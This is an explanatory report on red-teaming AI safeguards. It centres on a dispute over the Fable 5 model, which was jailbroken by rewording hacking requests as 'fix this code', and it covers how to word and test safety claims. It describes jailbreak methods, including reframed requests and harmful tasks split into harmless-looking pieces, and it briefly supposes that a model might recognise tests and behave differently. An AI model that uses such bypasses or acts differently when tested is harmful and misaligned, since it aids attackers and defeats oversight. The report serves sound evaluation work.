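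The UK institute tested the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its red team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacking computers, such as how to find and exploit flaws. After about two more days, the team had extended the method to longer tasks in which the model used software tools, and the model sometimes completed several malicious steps in a row. The team could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. The institute called these interim results from a compressed test and warned that the times do not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

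Whether this fits Anthropic's claim depends on the wording. The launch announcement accurately said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", and that the UK institute had made progress towards one. The statement of 12 June left out both the limit to long tasks and the institute's progress. A single method that gets answers in several areas of hacking comes close to meeting that statement's definition of a universal jailbreak, which does not require long tasks. The institute did not call its jailbreak universal, so the later claim may be technically true. But someone who read only that version would have thought the safeguards stronger than the tests had shown.

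In the system card, Anthropic also wrote that it expected the classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts. For single questions, the classifiers had held for a few hours. Another outside partner had tried single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and none of them worked, so a developer who had relied on that partner alone would have missed the weakness.

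### The Amazon bypass and the government's order

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, also tested Fable 5. The fullest public description of their work is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's paper. The researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

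On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary. The next day the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that, according to White House adviser David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not been told of a security threat before then. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended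 Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company.

Beyond Amazon's examples, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). One official complained, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Another argued that models from other companies did not pose the same risk, because none of them exceeded Mythos's level of capability. On this view, the model's capability matters most, and a safeguard that three ordinary words can bypass is a poor one for the most capable hacking model in the world. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* similarly argued that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, the risk might be large enough to justify intervention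 in any other technology.

The government also ran its own tests. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made the company go further (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). According to AInauten, a news site summarising *WIRED*'s reporting, the NSA concluded that users could disable Fable 5's guardrails and reach restricted abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. That would be a much more serious failure than the one Amazon described, but outsiders can't apply the five checks to it without knowing the method and the number of attempts.

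Anthropic replied that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. It said it had told users at launch to expect such jailbreaks and had government approval for the release. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were very good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good" (Kahn 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Moussouris did not consider the behaviour a bypass, because people who defend software need a model that will find a flaw, fix it and test the repair. She added that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

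Some security experts also criticized Anthropic. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) presented the episode as a plain failure of a model that was supposed to be safe. The Decoder recalled that Amodei had said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death", which is hard to reconcile with treating this one as minor.

### What the bypass gave an attacker

Nobody seriously disputed that the bypass worked. The disagreement was about whether it mattered.

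Most of the output was harmless or helpful, since a patch repairs a flaw. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use that knowledge too. The single exploit demonstration is harder to excuse. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said Amazon was mainly concerned about such "proofs of concept", which security teams also use to understand flaws. Anthropic called the work routine and defensive, but later listed exploit development, in a post on its safeguards, as a "high-risk" use that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block, and by that standard the classifiers failed at least once.

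Anthropic's main defence was that other tools could do the same. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Amazon's examples would therefore have given an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere.

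This does not show that the technique was harmless. If a weak model can find every flaw in a test, a strong model can't do visibly better, however much the jailbreak has unlocked. To learn whether "fix this code" also unlocked Fable 5's special abilities, testers would have to try it on code whose flaws weaker models miss. Anthropic does not mention such a test in its account of the episode, so its statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" is another null result, from a search with a low detection rate.

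As far as anyone has shown, the bypass was narrow and worked only on requests to repair code, not on requests to write ransomware or break into a network. It was also easy to repeat, since anyone could type the three words, although turning the answers into working scripts took some skill.

| Claim about Fable 5 | After the Amazon bypass |
|---|---|
| Nobody can jailbreak it | Refuted, though Anthropic had said that perfect resistance was probably impossible |
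| The classifiers block all exploit development | Refuted by the one demonstration |
| No tester has found a universal jailbreak | Still standing; the UK institute's result is the greater threat to it |
| Universal jailbreaks are slow and costly to find | Still standing, because this jailbreak was narrow |
| The safeguards resist attack better than those of earlier models | Still standing; an automated attacker completed 5% of Anthropic's test tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 |
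| A jailbreak of Fable 5 gives attackers nothing new | Neither refuted nor shown, because the test used flaws that weaker models could find |

### Two scales for severity

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

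Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The total sets a level that assessors may raise, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but may not lower.

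If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner can find it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would presumably also be a CJS-0, however easy it was to repeat. That may be the right score, but one party to the dispute led the drafting of the scale that would score the disputed bypass at zero. The rule also lets companies whose models share the same fault point to one another and each score their own jailbreak at zero, even if all the models together have made attacks much easier than they were a year before.

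The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had proposed different criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends judging a jailbreak by its universality, its depth, what it unlocks and how widely it could spread.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the result? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
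| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How long a task does it survive? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How easily can others use it? | Ease of weaponization; discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth ranges from single answers to longer conversations to long tasks that the model carries out on its own. This scale would have helped describe the UK institute's jailbreak, which worked well on single questions, sometimes worked on several steps, and did not work reliably on whole attacks. Anthropic's draft is more specific about how to combine the scores, whereas CNAS only asks for a stronger response to a higher risk.

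CNAS also differs on who should do the scoring. It wants CAISI and the NSA to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try it on other companies' models. The government would then make the comparison with other tools instead of the developer, who has the most to gain from finding that a jailbreak is unremarkable.

A severity scale also changes what a null result covers. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". On the draft scale, that does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks, which are one level down.

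### What a repair does to earlier evidence

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it said, the model might give information too limited to help an attacker. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, roughly as Moussouris had predicted.

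A repair changes the system that was tested, so the developer has to decide which earlier results still apply. If the repair only adds a block on top of the existing ones, every attack that failed before should still fail, so the earlier null results still apply. But if the developer retrains the model or replaces a classifier, an attack that used to fail may now work.

The earlier failure raises a different problem. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails on fewer than one prompt in 1,000. By the exact version of the rule of three, this takes 2,995 clean trials. If the testers see one failure and count it, they need enough trials that a system failing once in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of producing one failure or none:

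(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05.

With p at 0.001, n comes to about 4,740 trials in all.

After a repair, the developer may feel entitled to treat the system as new, forget the failure and run 2,995 fresh trials. This looks strict, because it gives no credit for the clean trials before the failure. Bev Littlewood and David Wright examined the practice for safety-critical software in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1997), and showed that it is not always the cautious choice. They proposed Bayesian rules for deciding how much more testing a program needs after a failure and a fix. The simpler arithmetic above gives a similar result:

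| Trial on which the failure occurred | Further clean trials if the system counts as new | Further clean trials if the old failure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2,995 | About 4,730 |
| 1,000th | 2,995 | About 3,740 |
| 1,750th | 2,995 | About 2,990 |
| 2,900th | 2,995 | About 1,840 |

A failure on the tenth trial gives the developer a strong reason to expect more faults, and restarting the count from zero after a repair ignores that evidence. If the failure comes late, counting it requires less new testing than restarting, because the earlier clean trials count too. Including those trials is justified only if the repair made nothing worse. A developer who isn't sure whether the repair worked, or whether it did damage, can work out how many new trials each method requires and run the larger number.

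Starting the test over is especially risky if the developer does it repeatedly. A system that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 trials by luck. If the repairs do nothing and the developer restarts the test after every failure, the chance of at least one pass reaches 51% by the fourteenth run. The developer could then truthfully report that the latest version passed 2,995 trials, so readers need to know how many earlier versions failed.

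These calculations help less when an attacker adapts, and a successful repair is then weak evidence of safety. A repair to Fable 5 could teach the classifier to recognise any request that makes the model reveal flaws in code, or it could teach it to recognise only Amazon's prompts. Both repairs would block Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore close to 1, and a reviewer cannot tell from the 99% figure which repair Anthropic made.

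Repeating the same technique in different words does not help, because the rewordings are not independent trials. The useful tests are those the repair was not designed to handle. One example is a request to translate old code into a safer language, which also requires a model to identify what is unsafe about the code. Anthropic lists such translation among the benign uses that its classifiers are not meant to block. The company may well be right to allow it, but the example shows how hard it is to separate one defensive request from similar ones.

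Experience before the launch also suggests that attackers can adapt. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside companies that tested Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, found a way to make the model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Anthropic then changed the safeguards, and the company's experts needed five days to make the attack work on the launch version. The change made the attack harder, but retesting only the original attack would have made the problem look fixed.

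A developer can get better evidence by having one team repair the failure and another, which has not seen the examples used in training, write new variants of the attack. If the second team tries 59 sufficiently different variants and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the share that would work is about 5%. This bound applies only to the kinds of variant the team can think of. FAR.AI's later test of Fable 5 had a similar limit because it used a fixed pool of techniques.

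## Wording the claim and judging someone else's

After a red team finishes and the developer fixes what it found, someone has to summarize the outcome in a sentence or two, which is all most readers will see. The exercise may have involved 20 attackers working for three weeks on one version of the model, but the summary often mentions none of this. A developer who fills in a record of the exercise before writing the summary can check each word against it.

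### Filling in the record

Kaur offers a 22-field template that a developer completes for each category of harm before using the result in a safety case. The first eight rows below are the template's main fields, and the last five are additions for exercises with live attackers.

| Field | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Fault sought | The kind of harm, the threat it stands for, and what counts as a failure |
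| Unit of trial | Prompt, response or whole campaign |
| Counts | Exact numbers of failures and trials, in the same unit |
| Dependence | How strongly results of similar trials agree, or a cautious upper limit |
| Detection rate (q1) | How many known faults the same procedure found, and which ones it missed |
| Background rate (q0) | How often the procedure reports a failure in an acceptable system, or an upper limit |
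| Upper bound | The 95% bound on the failure rate, with and without an allowance for dependence |
| Claim licensed | The strongest claim that the figures support |
| Attackers | Their number, skill, tools and pay, and the hours each one worked |
| Access | What they could see, and what the rules stopped them from doing |
| System version | The model snapshot, the filters and the settings |
| Dates and stopping rule | When the exercise ran, and what the organisers had agreed about ending it |
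| Expiry | The events after which the developer will withdraw the claim until it has retested |

Before the exercise starts, the developer should decide what fault to look for, what counts as one trial and when to stop. Kaur wants developers to register these choices publicly, along with the failure rate they hope to detect, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

To fill in the "claim licensed" field, Kaur ranks claims by the number of clean trials they need. Any clean run, however short, supports an upper bound on the failure rate. If the unacceptable failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, a developer with 3,000 clean prompts may also claim that an unacceptable model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, and that the test at least doubled the odds that the model is acceptable, but not that it raised them tenfold. If the harm is too rare for any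 affordable test to detect, the entry should record that and list the other evidence.

Kaur thinks laboratories already hold the data needed to fill in the template. That seems too optimistic about the detection and background rates, which require separate exercises on systems with and without planted faults. The counts, however, would take almost no effort to publish. Even so, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator in nine developer documents, and it came without the information about dependence that a reader would need to interpret it.

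The developer starts with the counts and the upper bound, then limits the claim to the attackers, access and system version tested. The claim should leave out words such as "extensive" and "robust" unless the record supports them. "Extensive" needs a number of hours, and "robust" needs a failure rate or a comparison under the same attacks. A developer who never measured the detection rate can still report how often similar attackers might succeed, but has no basis for saying that the system probably lacks the fault.

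### How developers have worded their results

The table compares five wordings from three developers. The oldest of the three Anthropic wordings is from the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which defends the company's protections against its models helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The other two are from the 2026 system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI's wording is from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind's is from a research paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and describes a goal for its safety cases, not a test result.

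| Wording | Literal meaning | What a reader may infer | Figures missing from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: in over 3,000 hours, "no red teamer found a universal jailbreak" | The people invited to attack an early version of the filters did not break it across most questions | The filters in use are equally strong | Detection rate; hours spent on the filters in use |
| Anthropic on Opus 5, July 2026: one firm "did not find any new universal jailbreak strategies" | The firm found no strategy that was both new and universal | No universal jailbreak works | Detection rate; results for older strategies |
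| Anthropic on Fable 5.1, September 2026: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" | Anthropic knows of no jailbreak at the top level of its scale | Anthropic knows of no serious jailbreak | Number of jailbreaks at each lower level; hours; detection rate |
| OpenAI, September 2026: "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Attacks succeed less often than on the earlier model | The model is hard to break | Both success rates; the attackers' effort |
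| Google DeepMind, April 2025: "misuse risk is tolerably low" | Its safety cases should demonstrate this | Google DeepMind has fixed a tolerable level | The level |

The Fable 5.1 sentence depends on what "critical" means. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that took an expert a month to find might not count as critical. Anthropic says the same about Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the statement doesn't show which of the three models resists attack best.

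The same card later gives more useful figures. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The testers found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one only involved finding and patching a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that looked harmless individually, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the goal. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working attack, and in each of the four a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

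Anthropic did not count any of the 11 as a break of its safeguards. OpenAI might have counted some of them, because its threat model for GPT-6 Astra explicitly covers users who combine individually permitted steps, across sessions and tools, into something harmful. Neither definition is wrong, but the number of failures could be zero, four or ten depending on the definition, so a developer has to choose one before seeing the transcripts. Anthropic also says it expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. It could test this by giving those models the same tasks alone.

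The card also describes an automated attack by Gray Swan, which tried to extract useful answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both good and bad uses. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. These counts are more informative about Fable 5.1 than the headline sentence, because a reader can use them to calculate a 95% upper bound of about 3% on this attacker's success rate on harmful questions, if the questions were roughly independent.

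For Opus 5, Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, using prompts specific to that task. A second firm, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none. Both attacked an earlier snapshot of the model. Anthropic is confident that the results represent the final version because its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots. That is plausible for filters separate from the model, but Anthropic could check it by rerunning a sample of the attacks on the final version.

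OpenAI's comparison favours the newer model in one respect. The prompts in its fixed test were written by attacking models to get past earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI reduced a related problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also ran a better test, in which attackers adjust to the model's replies over several turns. The model succeeds in this test only if it withstands all of a given number of attempts. OpenAI shows how the success rate changes as that number grows, so a reader can look up the result for an attacker with ten attempts or a hundred.

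OpenAI wrote that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't give the number of requests alongside these figures. If there were 200, the 95% interval for Astra would run from about 87% to 95%. With 2,000, it would run from about 90% to 93%. The improvement would be clear in both cases, but Astra's failure rate could be as high as 13% with 200 requests, compared with 10% with 2,000.

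Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning to its section on alignment that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is true and worth saying, but unlike a bound, it doesn't show how much the clean results do establish.

Anthropic's 2025 wording is the best of the five. The report gives the number of people (405) and hours involved. It also explains that the result might not carry over to the deployed system, because that system's filters were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, other questions might be easier to get answers to, and attackers would adapt. Anthropic was less careful in June 2026, when its statement before Fable 5's withdrawal left out an earlier qualification that limited the claim to long tasks.

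### Turning attackers' effort into estimated risk

Even with a well-worded null result, a regulator still doesn't know how much harm the remaining weaknesses might allow. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a hypothetical developer could argue that its assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year. The developer considers novice attackers who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend at least two weeks on an attempt.

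The developer first measures effort. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need answered, and a red team tries to get them past the safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer just tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures. It then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

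The next step converts effort into harm, using the formula

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for one with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

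In the formula, safeguards add delay. If an attacker needs r answers to reach a given chance of success, and an unguarded assistant would supply Q per day, the attacker needs r/Q days. Safeguards raise this to r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time predicted from the red team's results.

Suppose attackers need 100 answers and can use five a day, so an attempt takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant. Suppose ten people try each year, 60% of them would persist for 20 days, those who get all the answers succeed 10% of the time, and each success does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is 10 × 0.6 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $600 million a year. If safeguards add two days per answer, an attempt takes 220 days. If only 1% of attackers would persist that long, the expected damage falls to $10 million a year.

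A universal jailbreak removes most of this benefit, because an attacker does the work of finding it once and then gets every answer quickly. If somebody publishes one, others don't have to do even that work, and the figure in the example returns to $600 million a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore make the developer's response part of the argument. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps red-teaming it after release, and repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold. The red team may search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers could.

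To check whether a month is fast enough, the paper simulates a universal jailbreak appearing after release. With its example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to complete an attempt. A different threat could leave much less time. The paper warns that its approach doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests, and Anthropic likewise says its protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough.

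The weakest assumption is that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. In the safety case, this counts as a cautious assumption based on expert judgement, but it seems to understate the risk. News of a working jailbreak would probably attract people who had thought the attack was too hard for them. If attempts tripled, the $600 million in the example would become $1.8 billion, and the risk would cross the threshold sooner than in the simulation. A developer could fix this by rerunning the simulation with several times as many attempts.

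More generally, experts have little data for estimating inputs such as the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. Anthropic declined to put a figure on this kind of risk in its 2025 report because it saw no solid real-world statistics to base one on. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more useful than no model. That seems right if people use it to see which inputs matter most, but less so if they quote its output as the actual risk.

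If no red-teamer gets any requests answered, every curve stays at zero and there is no trend to extend. The developer should then use the lower limit on the time to failure in the formula, not an infinite delay.

### What official bodies ask for

The safety case follows a process in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. For instance, a usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer then lists its safeguards, including those that keep attackers out altogether and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.

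Next, the developer gathers evidence, which may come from red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks. The institute considers it important for third parties to collect some of this evidence or assess it. The developer also plans regular retests, since new jailbreaks can make old results obsolete. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. The institute recommends showing this reasoning to outsiders for criticism and publishing it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

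Readers may mistake the UK AI Security Institute's involvement for approval. When the institute began testing models, techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label a system "safe" or "unsafe". Its testing often finds faults. In one collaboration, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI used some of them to improve its filters. The claim "tested by the UK AI Security Institute" is therefore no evidence of safety unless the developer also reports what the institute found.

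The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further in some respects. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic lists it among the rules that its compliance framework covers. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should test how well safeguards withstand attacks, including jailbreaking, and whether they could become less effective. They should also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. In a report to the EU's AI Office, they must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Those conditions are the same as the expiry entry in the record above.

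Outside such schemes, developers mostly decide for themselves what to report. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but note that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to make a claim about Assistant 4.1, an invented chatbot with filters against questions about chemical weapons. Before testing, it defines a universal jailbreak as a single method that gets the chatbot to answer at least eight of ten set questions, each at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. It hires 20 experts to attack the launch version for 40 hours each. They work separately without sharing notes, and they see at once when a filter blocks them. The company agrees to stop after these 20 campaigns, whatever they find, and none of them produces a universal jailbreak.

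The company also tests how well its testers find weaknesses. It makes ten copies of the system, plants a different weakness in each, and has experts from the same pool attack each copy for 40 hours. They find eight of the ten weaknesses.

The unit of trial is the campaign, so the result is zero failures in 20 trials, however many thousands of prompts the experts sent. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar campaign succeeds is

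1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

If each expert's true chance of producing a universal jailbreak were 14%, five more experts would have a 53% chance of producing at least one.

The bound describes what similar attackers could do and doesn't depend on the detection rate. The company needs the detection rate if it also wants to claim that the system probably has no weakness like the planted ones. Staff replay every reported jailbreak before counting it, so the company assumes a background rate of 1% per campaign and states that this is an assumption. With a detection rate of 80%, the formula for independent null campaigns gives a likelihood ratio of (0.99 / 0.20)^20, or nearly 80 trillion.

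That figure is not credible, because the two missed weaknesses may be of a kind that these experts never find. In that case, an unacceptable system would have about a 20% chance of surviving all 20 campaigns. An acceptable one would have an 82% chance (0.99^20), so the ratio is only about 4. The detection rate is also uncertain. Finding eight out of ten is consistent with a true rate as low as 44%, which would reduce the ratio to about 1.5. A reviewer who started at even odds would then be between 59% and 80% confident that the system has no such weakness.

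The company then looks at the two weaknesses the experts missed. Both involved spreading a harmful request over several separate conversations, and they were the only planted weaknesses of that kind. The company therefore excludes such attacks from the claim. Since it noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, it should plant more weaknesses of this kind and of other kinds next time to check whether the pattern is real.

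It would claim too much to say that "leading experts have confirmed that nobody can bypass Assistant 4.1's chemical-weapons safeguards." The experts showed only that they did not bypass the safeguards in 40 hours each.

The following sentence claims too little: "Our testers found no universal jailbreak, but red-teaming can never prove safety, so we draw no conclusion." If expert testers like these could break the system half the time, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about one in a million, so the company can conclude that the system is harder to break than that.

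A suitable claim would be: "In October 2026, 20 experts working separately for 40 hours each found no universal jailbreak for chemical-weapons questions in Assistant 4.1 with its launch filters. A similar attempt might still succeed up to 14% of the time (95% upper bound). We make no claim about attacks spread over several conversations, because our testers missed both planted weaknesses of that kind."

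The company should publish the expiry conditions next to this sentence. The claim lapses if the company retrains the model or the filters, if somebody publishes a new kind of attack, or if a much stronger AI attacker becomes available. To claim that the model has no disposition to deceive, the company would also have to allow for the possibility that the model recognizes tests, which limits the likelihood ratio to 1/a no matter how many campaigns the company runs.

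### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should ask about testers' financial incentives, because testers may gain more from a clean result than from finding a failure. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for defeating the safeguards, replacing those who perform much worse than the others, and ensuring that none own shares in the developer. The size of the reward matters too. Anthropic calculated that its top bounty of $26,000 came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours, which was the average time for the four people who had answered all eight questions in its public challenge.

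The stopping rule matters because a developer can keep testing until it gets a good run, just as it can by restarting a test after every repair. If a system fails one campaign in ten, a developer will need about 72 campaigns on average to get 20 clean ones in a row.

- What would have counted as a failure, and who decided that before the test?
- Did the testers attack the version that the public uses, with the same filters and settings?
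- How many separate campaigns did they run, and how long did the most persistent tester work?
- What could the testers see, and what did the rules forbid?
- How many planted faults did the same team find, and what kinds did it miss?
- How often does the team report failures in systems that are acceptable?
- Which apparent failures did the developer exclude, and did anyone outside the company check?
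- Who paid the testers, and would they have earned more by finding a failure?
- Did the organisers fix the stopping rule beforehand, and how many earlier runs or versions failed?
- Could the model have recognised the test, and would that have changed its behaviour?
- What has changed since the test, and what would make the developer withdraw the claim?
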